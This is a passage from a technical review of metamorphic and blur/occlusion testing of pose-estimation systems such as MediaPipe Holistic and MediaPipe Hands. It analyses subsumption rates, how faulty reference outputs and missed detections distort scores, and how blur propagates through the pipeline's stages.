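Metamorphic testing's advantage over labelled testing may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that labelled testing found more faults overall, although metamorphic rules caught some that it missed. The researchers also checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. That percentage can't be applied to pose models, because free text is harder to compare than coordinates, but Duran and colleagues report no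 similar check of their own violations.

### The subsumption rate

To find redundant rules, Duran and colleagues use the idea of subsumption. In their words, rule M₁ subsumes rule M₂ if M₁ detects a failure on every image on which M₂ does. A tester could then run M₁ alone. If F₁ and F₂ are the two failure sets, F₂ must lie entirely inside F₁, and the natural measure of partial subsumption is the share of F₂ that F₁ contains. The printed formula divides by the size of the other set:

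SubRate(M₁, M₂) = (number of images in both F₁ and F₂) / (number of images in F₁).

This rate equals 1 when F₁ lies inside F₂. By the verbal definition, M₂ then subsumes M₁, so the formula and the definition give opposite directions of subsumption.

The difference matters for blur. On film frames, a horizontal blur of length 5 causes about 73 failures and one of length 11 causes about 191, with 67 frames failing under both. The strong blur therefore catches 67/73, or 92%, of the failures that the weak blur causes, while the weak blur catches 67/191, or 35%, of those that the strong blur causes. A reader who follows the verbal definition would look up the strong blur as M₁, find 0.35, and wrongly conclude that it catches about a third of the weak blur's failures.

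The paper's comment on the blur results is also confusing. It states that one might expect settings with "more discrete blur" to subsume those with stronger blur, where "discrete" is probably a slip for "discreet", meaning slight. By the verbal definition, this would mean that slight blur catches every failure that strong blur causes, which nobody would expect. By the printed formula, it means that failures under slight blur recur under strong blur, which is the usual assumption and the condition for nested failure sets. The formula also assigns a rate of 1 to a rule that is never violated, which makes sense only on this second reading, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

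### Blur failures on film frames

The paper gives the blur results as a grid of subsumption rates, without counts. (The grid states no threshold, but the entries it shares with another grid match the values for body keypoints at 0.2.) The counts follow from the other results. Greyscale failed on 38.5% of the 835 film frames, or about 321. Of these, 39% also failed under horizontal blur of length 11, which is about 125 frames. The same 125 frames make up 65% of all failures under that blur, so the total must be about 125/0.65, or roughly 190. Working through the grid in this way, and keeping only whole numbers that fit the rounded rates, gives approximately these numbers of failures:

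| Direction | Length 5 | Length 7 | Length 9 | Length 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 73 | 100 | 151 | 191 |
| 40° | 83 | 99 | 122 | – |
| 70° | 75 | 96 | 124 | 166 |
| 100° | 72 | 94 | 122 | 177 |

As expected, longer blurs cause more failures on average in every blur direction, and the number of failures more than doubles between lengths 5 and 11.

Only pairs of blurs with the same direction can show whether the failure sets are nested, because otherwise length and direction both change. The grid contains 21 such pairs. For each, the next table gives the percentage of failures under the shorter blur that recur under the longer one.

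| Lengths compared | 0° | 40° | 70° | 100° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 89 | 93 | 87 | 88 |
| 5 and 9 | 90 | 90 | 84 | 89 |
| 5 and 11 | 92 | – | 88 | 88 |
| 7 and 9 | 94 | 91 | 97 | 89 |
| 7 and 11 | 90 | – | 95 | 90 |
| 9 and 11 | 94 | – | 93 | 96 |

No entry reaches 100, so the failure sets are not nested in any direction, but the exceptions are few. Of the 100 frames that fail under horizontal blur of length 7, about 10 pass at length 11. A tester who ran only the longest horizontal blur would miss these 10 and perhaps a few more that fail only at length 5 or 9. If failures at different lengths were independent, the longest blur would catch only about 23% of the failures at length 5, because the model fails on about 23% of all frames under the longest blur.

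Blur direction matters more than the paper's discussion suggests. Only 66% of the frames that fail under horizontal blur of length 5 also fail under blur of the same length at 100 degrees. When both length and direction change, 68% to 94% of the frames that fail under the shorter blur also fail under the longer one. Reading the whole grid at once mixes pairs that differ in direction with pairs that differ only in length, which makes the effect of length look less orderly than it is.

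Other transformations show the same pattern. Of the film frames that fail when the resolution falls to 70%, 14% pass when it falls to 20%. Among frames that fail when the picture is squeezed to 80% of its width, about 10% of the film frames and 8% of the sign-language frames pass at 60%.

### Blur failures on sign-language frames

The grid for PHOENIX looks far more chaotic, with many rates of exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, because very few frames failed. Out of 55,775 frames, the smallest whole numbers that fit the rates are 3 failures for horizontal blur of length 7, 12 for length 9 and about 76 (0.14%) for length 11. At 40 and 70 degrees, blur of length 5 caused no failures, so the rates of 1 throughout those rows come from the special case in the formula and are not evidence of perfect nesting.

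The model failed on few frames, but some that failed under a short blur passed under longer ones. At least one frame failed under horizontal blur of length 5, and every frame that did so passed at lengths 7, 9 and 11. For blur at 100 degrees, the failure rates are consistent with two failures at length 5. One of those frames failed again at length 7, and both passed at lengths 9 and 11. However, every frame that failed under horizontal blur of length 7 also failed at lengths 9 and 11.

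These cases show that nesting can fail even with a plain background and a clearly visible signer, but there are too few to estimate how often it does. They also cover only the body keypoints. Duran and colleagues published no blur results for the hands, which move fastest in signing and which the model loses far more often.

### The clean output as a reference

All these results measure how far the model's output moves from its output for the clean image, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the model places a whole skeleton 0.3 shoulder widths too far left in the clean image, in the correct position under weak blur, and 0.25 shoulder widths too far left under strong blur. The measured change is then 0.3 shoulder widths for weak blur and only 0.05 for strong blur, although the output under weak blur is the correct one.

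| | Error against the true position | Error against the clean output |
|---|---|---|
| Weak blur | 0 | 0.30 |
| Strong blur | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Strong blur causes a larger error than weak blur when the output is compared with the ground truth, but a smaller one when it is compared with the model's output on the clean frame. With the clean output as the reference and a threshold of 0.2, the frame fails under weak blur and passes under strong blur. A faulty reference can therefore create an apparent exception to nesting, the pattern in which frames that fail under weak blur also fail under strong blur.

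The size of this distortion has a simple limit. For any keypoint, let c be the distance between the clean output and the truth, m the distance between the clean and blurred outputs, and t the distance between the blurred output and the truth. These are the three sides of a triangle, so

m − c ≤ t ≤ m + c.

If the clean output is accurate to within 0.05 shoulder widths, a measured change of 0.30 means the true error under blur is between 0.25 and 0.35. The same range applies to the median if no keypoint in the clean image is off by more than 0.05. If the clean output is off by 0.30, the true error under blur could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60 for the same measured change.

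On film frames, the clean outputs used as the reference are often poor. Almost a quarter of them missed the labelled positions by more than 0.2 shoulder widths, and these frames are especially likely to violate a rule. They account for about 70% of the violations under mirroring and 36% of those under greyscale. In 19 frames, the model found nobody in the clean image but found someone in the mirror image, so the error was in the clean output and mirroring corrected it.

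The reference is often missing for hands. In 20 PHOENIX videos with no added blur, O'Brien and colleagues found that MediaPipe returned no usable left hand in 20% of the frames with active signing and no usable right hand in 24%. If the hand is also missing after a transformation, MeT-Pose counts the pair as a pass.

A tester could use the film labels to find out how many of the exceptions under blur are real, either by keeping only the frames with an accurate clean output or by measuring the error of every blurred output against the labels. Duran and colleagues published neither comparison for blur.

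### Naturally blurred hands

In *VERA-Hand*, Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi (2026) avoided the problem of finding a reliable reference by testing MediaPipe Holistic and five other systems against hand positions that people had checked. They used 10,768 video frames of 13 people controlling a touchless screen with gestures, and the blur comes from the movement itself. They used Holistic's output as a first draft of the labels and then corrected it, adding about 1,381 missing hands and deleting 1,387 false ones. To avoid favouring Holistic, they left hands out of the main comparison if its first draft was already almost exactly right.

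The hands fall into three groups, based on speed of movement and sharpness of the image. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of keypoints whose distance from the labelled position is at most a tenth of the hand's size, counting only hands that the model found. The detection score, from 0 to 1, penalises both missed hands and false detections.

| | Sharp | Medium | Blurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint accuracy | 48.5% | 42.4% | 39.7% |
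| Detection score | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.845 |

Holistic placed keypoints less accurately as blur increased but detected hands about equally well in all three groups. Blur can therefore degrade one part of a system's output while barely affecting another, which a single error score would hide. The accuracy figures are consistent with the rising failure counts on film frames. They can't be used to determine whether images that fail at one blur level also fail at higher levels, because each group contains different images, and faster hands may also be in more difficult positions.

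### Possible causes of the exceptions

Duran and colleagues write that the lack of a clear order is "probably" due to the complexity of Holistic, which combines separate models for the body, face and hands, but they ran no experiment to test this. They tested only Holistic and examined only its final output, so their results cannot show whether a simpler model would behave differently or which part of Holistic produces the exceptions.

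There are at least three other possible explanations, including the faulty reference and the threshold. Because of the threshold, a frame with an error of 0.21 under weak blur and 0.19 under strong blur counts as an exception, even though the two outputs are almost equally far from the clean one. The published grids don't show which exceptions are near-ties like this and which are frames where the model loses the person under weak blur but detects them again under strong blur.

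A third possible cause is the blurred image itself. A longer blur can bring back a fine pattern that a shorter one removed, and on a small pixel grid a longer kernel may also point in a slightly different direction. But the exceptions also occur with horizontal kernels, which keep the same direction at every length, so a change of direction cannot explain all of them. Testing the paper's explanation would require recording the input and output of each part of Holistic as the blur grows.

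## How an image change passes through the stages of MediaPipe Holistic

MediaPipe Holistic runs up to eight neural networks on one image, and most of them work on a region that an earlier network helped to choose. A blur can therefore affect a hand keypoint by changing the pixels that the hand model receives, or by changing which part of the picture those pixels come from. The second effect can make a stronger blur less harmful than a weaker one in several ways.

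### From the whole frame to a hand crop

Grishchenko and Bazarevsky (2020), in *MediaPipe Holistic*, describe the sequence in the original release:

| Stage | Networks | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | 1 | Find a person in the frame |
| Body model | 1 | Place 33 keypoints, using an input of 256 × 256 pixels |
| Re-crop models | 3 | Correct the regions around the two hands and the face |
| Hand and face models | 3 | Place 21 keypoints on each hand and 468 on the face |

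Between the body model and the re-crop models, a few lines of arithmetic turn the body keypoints into three rough regions of interest. The software skips the networks for any hand or face that lies outside the frame, so some images need fewer than eight networks. At the end, it merges all the keypoints into one list.

Holistic works in stages because small body parts lose too much detail when the whole frame is shrunk. A hand 80 pixels long in a frame 1,280 pixels wide is only 16 pixels long once the frame has shrunk to a width of 256, so Holistic crops the hand from the full-resolution frame. According to *BlazePose GHUM Holistic* (Grishchenko, Bazarevsky and colleagues, 2022), Holistic does not use a single network with a larger input partly because it would have been slower. Its training would also have had to balance large and small body parts, because a one-pixel error matters more for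 a finger than for a hip.

#### The person detector and the body model

The first two networks come from BlazePose, Google's pose system for phones. Its person detector works by detecting faces. *BlazePose* (Bazarevsky, Grishchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that faces have strong contrast and look much the same from person to person, whereas boxes around whole bodies become ambiguous when people wave or hug. The detector also predicts the midpoint between the hips, the size of a circle around the whole body, and the body's tilt.

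This design assumes that the head is always visible, which is reasonable for someone using a phone app but not for every film frame. In single-image mode, a missed detection leaves the body model without a region to work on, so the output is empty even if the arms and legs are clearly visible.

After a successful detection, the software rotates and scales the picture so that the hips are in the centre, the line from hips to shoulders is vertical and the body fills the square. Bazarevsky and colleagues varied the scale and position by 10% during training to prepare the body model for imperfect alignment. If a blur moves the detector's circle by a few per cent, the resulting picture is still like those the model was trained on. They report no accuracy figures for larger shifts.

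The pose network was trained on images partly covered with coloured rectangles, so that it would learn to place hidden joints. It therefore gives a position even for a wrist that blur has made invisible, and the software can still mark out a hand region from that estimate.

#### The re-crop models

The hand model needs an accurate crop because its developers trained it on crops computed from all 21 hand keypoints, with only slight random changes. The body keypoints give a less precise crop. Training on rougher crops would have made the hand model more tolerant but, according to Grishchenko and colleagues, much less accurate, because a network small enough for a phone has limited capacity. They instead trained a separate re-crop model to correct the rough crop, which it receives at higher resolution than the body model's input. The re-crop model takes about a tenth as much computing time as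 the hand model.

Google's two descriptions give the following average errors. Hand error is a percentage of the hand's size, and face error is a percentage of the distance between the pupils.

| System | Hand error | Hand error in 3D | Face error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hand and face trackers | 9.8% | 20 mm | 3.1% |
| Holistic without re-crop models | 11.8% | 27 mm | 3.5% |
| Holistic with re-crop models | 9.7% | 18 mm | 3.1% |

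Without the re-crop models, Holistic was worse than the separate trackers it was meant to combine. Adding them reduced its hand error by about 18%, which is direct evidence that a later stage can correct an earlier one's mistakes, at least on average. The figures do not measure how often re-cropping makes a good region worse, or how well it works on blurred images.

### The rule for the hand region

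Moryossef (2024), in *Optimizing Hand Region Detection in MediaPipe Holistic Full-Body Pose Estimation*, sets out the arithmetic that produces the rough hand region. It uses three of the body model's keypoints: the wrist, the knuckle of the index finger and the knuckle of the little finger. The hand centre is a point between the knuckles, closer to the index finger:

centre = (2 × index knuckle + little-finger knuckle) / 3.

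If d is the distance from the wrist to this centre, the region is a square with

side = 5.4 × d.

The software then moves the square towards the fingertips by 0.2 × d and turns it to line up with the hand.

If the wrist is 40 pixels from the hand centre, the square is 216 pixels wide. If the body model places the wrist 4 pixels too far from the fingers, the distance grows by 10% to 44 pixels, and the square also grows by 10%, to about 238 pixels. When the whole of a 1,280-pixel frame fills the body model's input, those 4 pixels are less than one pixel of that input, so a tiny error in the body model's output can noticeably change what the hand model receives.

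The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the wrist is off by 4 pixels sideways, the distance barely changes (from 40 to 40.2 pixels), so the square stays about 217 pixels wide, but it turns by about 6 degrees.

The rule works best when the palm faces the camera. If the hand points at the camera, the wrist and knuckles appear very close together in the image. The distance between them shrinks much more than the visible hand does, so the region is too small. The rule doesn't use the body model's depth estimates, which could reveal the problem.

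Moryossef compared the rule's output with correct regions computed from hand-labelled keypoints, using a test set of 846 hands. Each hand's score was the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 57%, and the worst was 3%. A square of the right size and orientation scores 57% if it is displaced sideways by about 27% of its width. On average, the rule's regions were off by 30% in size and 32 degrees in orientation.

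Moryossef then trained three very small networks to predict the centre, size and direction from six body keypoints, including the elbow and shoulder, and their depth. The average overlap rose to 63% and the worst case to 16%. The size error fell to 18%, but the direction error rose to 57 degrees, so Moryossef recommends keeping the old rule for direction. The new regions were better than the old ones on 63% of the images, so the region did not improve for more than a third of the hands, even though the average did.

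All these figures describe the rough region before the re-crop model corrects it. Moryossef did not measure the final hand keypoints, and the images had no added blur. The re-crop model therefore often starts from a poor region even on a clean image, so blur can move that region closer to the correct one or further from it.

### How a stronger blur can do less harm

Google and Moryossef document the order of the stages, the region rule and the thresholds. Neither traced a blurred image through the stages, so the mechanisms below are inferences from the design unless a measurement is given.

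#### Pass/fail thresholds

Several networks in Holistic return a confidence score, and the software discards their output if the score is too low. Google's *Holistic landmark detection guide for Web* lists separate minimum scores for detecting a person, confirming that a body is present and confirming a hand, each 0.5 by default. At that setting, a hand that scores 0.51 gets 21 keypoints, while one that scores 0.49 gets none. O'Brien and colleagues observed in sign-language videos that when MediaPipe lost a hand, it lost all of that hand's keypoints at once.

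A threshold can turn a small reversal in the score into a large change in the output. If the score is 0.49 under weak blur and 0.51 under strong blur, the hand is missing in the first case and complete in the second. In a metamorphic test where the clean image has a hand, the error then drops from infinite to perhaps very small. The threshold alone does not make the effect non-monotonic. If the score falls steadily as the blur grows, it crosses 0.5 once and the hand stays lost.

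Holistic can also switch between people just as abruptly. It returns one person per image, described in MediaPipe's documentation for the older release as the "most prominent" one. If two actors in a film frame have nearly equal scores, a slight change in the blur could move the whole skeleton from one to the other, and a further change could move it back. This can't happen in the sign-language frames, which show a single signer.

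#### Different blur lengths at different stages

The same blur has different lengths in the networks' inputs. Shrinking a frame from 1,280 to 256 pixels wide shortens an 11-pixel blur to about 2 pixels. The hand crop comes from the original frame, where the blur is still 11 pixels long.

| Part of the frame | Width in the frame | Blur of 11 pixels as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 1,280 pixels | 0.9% |
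| Region around a person | 640 pixels | 1.7% |
| Rough region around a hand | 216 pixels | 5.1% |

The first two rows both apply to the body model, because its input depends on how much of the frame the person fills. For someone who needs a region 640 pixels wide, blurs of 5 and 11 pixels shrink to about 2 and 4 pixels in the body model's input. These may be too similar to affect its output very differently.

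Rotation also changes the blur's direction, because the software turns each hand crop so that the fingers point the same way. A horizontal blur in the frame therefore runs across the fingers in the crop of a raised hand and can merge them, but it runs along the fingers when the hand is stretched out to the side.

Blur harms detection more in some systems than in others. In Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi's test with naturally blurred hands, MediaPipe Hands, a separate Google system that looks for palms directly, had a detection score of 0.94 for sharp hands and 0.81 for blurry ones. The scores of two other systems, WiLoR and Sapiens2, hardly changed. WiLoR also uses a dedicated hand detector, so looking for hands directly does not by itself explain the drop. Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi did not test each system's detector and pose model separately, so their results can't show which stage is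 responsible.

Because the blur has a different length at each stage, each stage starts to fail at a different strength, and the mix of errors in the output changes as the blur grows. This difference alone cannot make a strong blur less harmful than a weak one, but it can distort a benchmark score. If testers measure accuracy only on the hands that a system finds, as Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi do for keypoint placement, the hardest hands may drop out of the average under strong blur. Accuracy can then seem to recover because the system has lost more hands.

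#### Shifted regions and errors that cancel

A shifted crop does not directly shift the keypoints, because the software uses the crop's location to convert the hand model's output back to positions in the frame. The harm comes from what the crop leaves out, or from an arrangement within the crop that was rare in the hand model's training data.

The rule for the hand region also allows errors to cancel. Suppose that blur moves the estimated wrist by w pixels and the estimated hand centre by c pixels, both towards the fingertips. With a true distance of 40 pixels, the side of the region becomes

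side = 5.4 × (40 + c − w).

The region's side length depends only on the difference between the two errors. If both errors are 30 pixels, the region is the right size, but if only the wrist is off by 30 pixels, the region shrinks to a quarter of its proper width. More blur can therefore improve the region even when it makes both keypoints less accurate.

This could reverse a test's result, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hand is 85 pixels long and its wrist is 40 pixels from the hand centre. Weak blur moves only the estimated wrist, while strong blur moves it slightly further and moves the estimated knuckles almost as far as the wrist.

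| | Clean | Weak blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the wrist (pixels) | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| Error of the hand centre (pixels) | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Estimated distance from wrist to centre (pixels) | 40 | 10 | 36 |
| Side of the rough region (pixels) | 216 | 54 | 194 |
| Share of the hand's length inside the region | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Hand score after re-cropping | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Result | Hand found | No hand | Hand found |

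Under weak blur, the region cuts off the fingertips and the wrist. Suppose the re-crop model can't recover them. The hand model then gives a score below 0.5, the software returns no hand, and the test records an infinite error. Under strong blur, the region is off-centre but contains the whole hand. The re-crop model centres it, and the hand model places the keypoints with a median error of, say, 0.15 hand sizes. At a threshold of 0.2, the image fails under weak blur and passes under strong blur, even though the body model's errors grew with each increase in blur.

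Similar effects occur in other systems built from several models. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system for self-driving cars in which one network estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the images from two cameras. Software converts the disparity into distances, which other networks use to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues replaced the disparity network with one whose average error was 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors to work with it, but the score of one car detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100.

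The average error did not show that the new network was more accurate within 20 metres (an error of 1.21 instead of 1.32) but less accurate beyond that (1.20 instead of about 1.11), where most of the cars were. A pedestrian detector's score fell even more, from 34.4 to 27.6, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noisier training examples of distant pedestrians. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, switching to the new disparity network raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

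Wu and colleagues also construct an example in which two models make opposite mistakes, a third model relies on both, and correcting one of the first two makes the final answer worse. Their example changes the models, whereas a blur test changes the images. In both cases, an earlier stage's average error predicts the final result poorly, because the next stage may depend on only some of the errors. In Holistic, the size of the hand region depends on the distance between the wrist and the hand centre, and the average error over all 33 body keypoints could rise while the estimate of that distance became more accurate.

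#### Repair by a later stage

Re-cropping may also produce a better result after a strong blur that shifts the rough crop than after a weak blur that shrinks it, as in the invented example. The re-crop model receives only the rough crop, so it is likely to correct an off-centre crop that contains the whole hand more easily than a small one that cuts off the fingers.

#### Which stages can affect the body keypoints

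The exceptions that Duran and colleagues found among blurred film frames concern body keypoints. According to Google's description, information passes from the body model to the hand and face models but not back. In the single-image mode that Duran and colleagues used, the exceptions therefore can't come from the six networks that handle the hands and face, or from the hand-region rule.

This narrows their suggestion that Holistic's complexity causes the exceptions. Within Holistic, only the person detector, the image alignment and the body model could be responsible. One way to separate them would be to blur the image but have the body model use the region found in the clean image. Exceptions that disappeared would be due to the detector or the alignment, and any that remained would come from the body model, the blurred pixels or the way the test measures errors.

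### Single images and video

In single-image mode, Holistic runs the person detector on every image and keeps nothing from one image to the next. In video mode, it normally runs the detector only at the start. After that, it uses the keypoints from the previous frame to select the region to process in the current one, and it can smooth the body keypoints over time. For the hands and face, it combines the region from the previous frame with the current body keypoints, which helps it track fast movements and avoid confusing the left and right hands.

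The same blurred frame can therefore give different results in the two modes. If blur makes the face-based detector fail, single-image mode produces an empty output. In video mode the same blur may do no harm, because the detector doesn't run while tracking succeeds. But if blur makes the model misplace the body in one video frame, the region used for the next frame can be wrong too.

In video mode, Holistic runs the detector again on the next frame only if the body model's score for the presence of a person falls below the tracking threshold. If a weak blur leaves the region badly placed but the score just above the threshold, tracking continues from that region and the error may last for several frames. A stronger blur that pushes the score below the threshold triggers a new search, which may correct the region. MediaPipe's documentation supports part of this account, stating that a higher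 tracking threshold can make the system more robust but slower.

On some platforms, Google's current software also has a live-stream mode that drops frames when the device is busy. Results in this mode can depend on the device's speed, so the ordinary video mode, which processes every frame in order, is better for repeatable tests.

### Changes in the current release

Google's *Holistic Landmarker*, the documentation for the current version, lists 553 keypoints instead of 543. The ten extra points mark the irises, which the older release added only on request. The older release let users set one threshold for detection and one for tracking. The current version lets them set separate minimum scores for face detection, face presence, person detection, body presence and hands, all 0.5 by default. Two more settings, both 0.3 by default, control when overlapping detections of faces or bodies count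 as duplicates.

The way the software locates the hands and face from the body keypoints may also have changed. The current documentation lists a face detector and a palm detector among the packaged models, but not the re-crop models. The separate threshold for face detection also suggests that the software now detects the face directly instead of relying only on the body keypoints. Google's error figures for re-cropping date from 2020 and 2022, so they may not describe the current version.

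According to the release notes in NewReleases' *MediaPipe v0.10.33*, this version restored the Holistic Landmarker to the Python package and added a validity check on regions of interest to one of the components that convert image crops into network inputs. Anyone who repeats Duran and colleagues' blur tests with a current installation may therefore be testing a different sequence of stages, and would need to record the version and all thresholds to make the results comparable.

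## Blur and occlusion tests on hand-pose models

A system that searches for hands directly can miss a hand before its keypoint model processes it, so scoring only the hands it finds hides much of the damage. When Pu and colleagues blurred photographs diagonally in an early metamorphic study, MediaPipe Hands missed at least half of the hands, and another detector, BodyHands, missed more than 80%. Yet over 87% of the poses that the two systems still returned were correct.

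### Models, images and pass criteria

MediaPipe Hands first detects a palm and then places 21 keypoints in the region around it. OpenPose can also place hand keypoints, but it needs a box around the hand as input, so Pu and colleagues paired it with BodyHands. NSRM has no detector, so it returns a pose for every image, even one without a hand.

The photographs come from FreiHAND and CMU Panoptic Hand, two public collections with labelled keypoints. Pu and colleagues took 3,000 images of empty hands and 2,500 of hands holding objects from each. Every image shows one hand and is 244 pixels wide. They transformed only the images of empty hands, and set four rules:

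| Change to the image | Settings | Expected effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Covering more and more keypoints | 1 to 21 black discs | A steady fall as the number of discs grows |
| Covering one finger | 4 discs | No large fall |
| Darkening or lightening | γ of 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.2 | No large fall |
| Motion blur | Horizontal, vertical and diagonal | No large fall |

These rules concern scores over a whole set of images, calculated by comparing predictions with labels. The published results therefore can't show whether an image that fails at one strength also fails at a greater one.

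A detected hand passes if the box around its keypoints and the labelled box share more than half of the total area they cover. The keypoints pass if they lie within 10 millimetres of the labels, halfway between two limits that FreiHAND's creators use. (NSRM returns positions in pixels, and Pu and colleagues do not explain how they converted these to millimetres.) They then compute

precision = correct / (correct + wrong),

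recall = correct / (correct + no output).

Most detection benchmarks would also count a wrongly placed hand as a missed one, which would lower recall. In this test, it lowers only precision, so NSRM has 100% recall no matter how bad its poses are.

### Blur direction and blur length

The blur kernel was a 20-by-20 grid with a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of ones through it. Recall for MediaPipe Hands stayed above 50% under horizontal and vertical blur, but not under diagonal blur. Recall for BodyHands with OpenPose tended to fall below 50% under blur in every direction, and vertical and diagonal blur did the most harm.

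The diagonal blur was 41% longer than the horizontal one (about 28 pixels from edge to edge, against 20), so diagonal movement is not necessarily harder for these models. A diagonal line of 14 cells, or 19.8 pixels, would have made a fairer comparison.

The longer diagonal blur also combines the effects of the other two. It spreads each point over 20 columns and 20 rows, so it softens vertical edges as much as the horizontal blur does, and horizontal edges as much as the vertical blur does. The horizontal and vertical blurs each leave one of these sets of edges sharp.

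All three blurs were strong for images of this size. The side of each Panoptic image is 2.2 times the hand's largest dimension, so the hand measures about 111 pixels. A 20-pixel blur is 18% of that, or roughly twice the width of a finger. A blur this strong can merge neighbouring fingers, so some of the failures may reflect lost detail more than a fault in the model. Pu and colleagues used only one kernel size, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a longer blur in the same direction does more harm.

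### Why precision stayed high

Precision excludes every hand for which a system returns nothing. A detector drops hands when its confidence is too low, and these are probably the hands whose keypoints would have been hardest to place, so precision stays high on the easier hands that remain. If BodyHands misses 80 of 100 hands and OpenPose estimates the pose correctly for 87% of the other 20, precision is 87%, but only about 17 of the 100 hands have a correct pose.

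Pu and colleagues did not check whether the blurred hands that BodyHands missed were the harder ones. One way to test this would be to give OpenPose the labelled box for every blurred hand, including the missed ones.

Missing hands can distort an average error even more than they distort precision. In this invented example, the numbers are errors in millimetres:

| Hand | Clean | Weak blur | Strong blur |
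|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 12 | Not found |
| D | 9 | 15 | Not found |
| Average over hands found | 5.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Precision at 10 mm | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Hands with a correct pose | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The average error falls from 8.5 millimetres under weak blur to 4.5 under strong blur, lower than on the clean images, even though no individual hand improves. It falls because the two worst hands are no longer included in the average. Precision recovers completely for the same reason. The scoring alone produces this non-monotonic effect.

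### Wrong poses instead of missing ones

Precision and recall together determine how many hands received a correct pose, a wrong pose or none. If P is precision and R is recall, the correct share of all hands is

1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1).

Applied to the keypoint results of Pu and colleagues on unaltered images, this gives the following percentages of correct, wrong and missing poses, in that order. (Rounding makes one entry add up to 99.)

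| Images | MediaPipe Hands | BodyHands with OpenPose | NSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreiHAND, empty hand | 94 / 1 / 5 | 79 / 1 / 20 | 84 / 16 / 0 |
| FreiHAND, with object | 84 / 2 / 14 | 82 / 3 / 15 | 79 / 21 / 0 |
| Panoptic, empty hand | 73 / 2 / 25 | 80 / 2 / 18 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Panoptic, with object | 51 / 4 / 45 | 39 / 45 / 15 | 41 / 59 / 0 |

On the Panoptic images with objects, MediaPipe Hands and NSRM fail on a similar share of hands, but MediaPipe mostly returns no pose, while NSRM returns a wrong one. NSRM's failures under blur also appear as lower precision. BodyHands with OpenPose returned more wrong poses than correct ones on the same Panoptic images, so using a detector does not guarantee high precision.

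NSRM's almost perfect result on empty Panoptic hands may owe something to the test images, since its own developers had cropped them.

Whether it is better for a model to miss a hand or return a wrong pose depends on the application. A program can respond to a missing hand, for example by waiting for the next frame, but it may have no way to recognise a wrong pose. Pu and colleagues recommend MediaPipe Hands and BodyHands with OpenPose for sign language because of their high precision. Later translation experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give reason to doubt this recommendation, because models that often left out hands tended to give worse translations.

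Some newer systems also detect hands that are not there. Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi found that Sapiens2, a large whole-body model, placed a second hand on top of the real one in 85% of cases. Blur barely changed its detection score, which was 0.67 for sharp hands and 0.66 for blurry ones, but the false detections kept both scores low.

### Covering the hand joint by joint

In the main occlusion test, Pu and colleagues used discs to cover the wrist, then the thumb, and then the other fingers in turn. They expected recall to decline steadily, but for MediaPipe Hands and for BodyHands with OpenPose it dropped sharply at levels 5, 9, 13 and 17, where the discs finished covering the thumb, index finger, middle finger and ring finger.

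Pu and colleagues explain the drops by the shape of the hand, since a finger contributes to the outline only if part of it is still visible. The size of the discs fits this explanation. Each disc is 20 pixels wide, and the joints along a finger are only about 15 pixels apart on an open hand of 111 pixels, so four discs merge into a bar that hides the finger.

Because this test always covered keypoints in the same order, it can't separate the effect of how many were covered from the effect of which ones. Covering one finger at a time can, because it hides four keypoints each time. Hiding the thumb generally did the most harm. It cut the recall of MediaPipe Hands by roughly 20% on FreiHAND and 40% on Panoptic, and that of BodyHands with OpenPose by about 40% on both.

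Expecting scores to decline steadily is also an odd test of quality, because a perfect model that inferred every hidden joint from the visible ones would show no decline and so fail. NSRM came closest to passing, with scores that fell continuously, while the other two systems' scores fluctuated more.

Even with all 21 keypoints covered, MediaPipe Hands and BodyHands with OpenPose had a precision above 40%. Pu and colleagues suggest that these systems use hand anatomy to estimate the positions of the hidden joints. The discs may instead reveal where the joints are, because each disc is centred on a keypoint and together they trace the hand. Precision was also measured only on the hands that the systems still detected.

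The results were more regular in the exposure test, where the strongest darkening and lightening did more harm than the milder versions. At the darkest setting, NSRM failed on more than half of the hands on average.

### Tests since 2023

Later experiments give more direct evidence about the detector's role. *Automated Patient Positioning with Learned 3D Hand Gestures* (2024) reports that MediaPipe's detector was only 57.6% accurate on clinical images, compared with 99.8% for a detector trained for the task. MediaPipe's keypoint model improved when given the second detector's hand regions but still performed much worse than a system designed for dim, low-resolution images, so both stages contributed to the errors.

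In *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026), the main obstacle was detecting the hand. MediaPipe found no hand in 37% of 347 first-person frames, and WiLoR found none in 32%. When either system did find a hand, about 95% of its outputs gave a robot a usable target.

Natural blur can reduce accuracy even on the hands a model detects. In tests by Benitez-Garcia and Takahashi, MediaPipe Hands accurately placed 65% of keypoints on sharp hands and 45% on blurry ones, among the hands it detected. Their combined score, which requires a system both to find a hand and to place at least half of its keypoints accurately, fell from 0.49 to 0.27.

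The same study may contain a real example of an error rate falling because the detector missed hands. RTMPose-Hand, which also has a separate detector, confused left and right on 4.0% of sharp hands but only 2.6% of blurry ones, while its detection score fell from 0.94 to 0.75. However, the sharp and blurry groups contain different hands, and MediaPipe Hands confused left and right more often under blur.

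#### Counting the missed hands

The simplest remedy is to count every missing output as a failure. To include missed hands in an average error, testers have to give each one a finite penalty. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Video Diffusion Models for Hand Motion Reconstruction*, substitute a standard hand with extended fingers for each missed one and measure its error:

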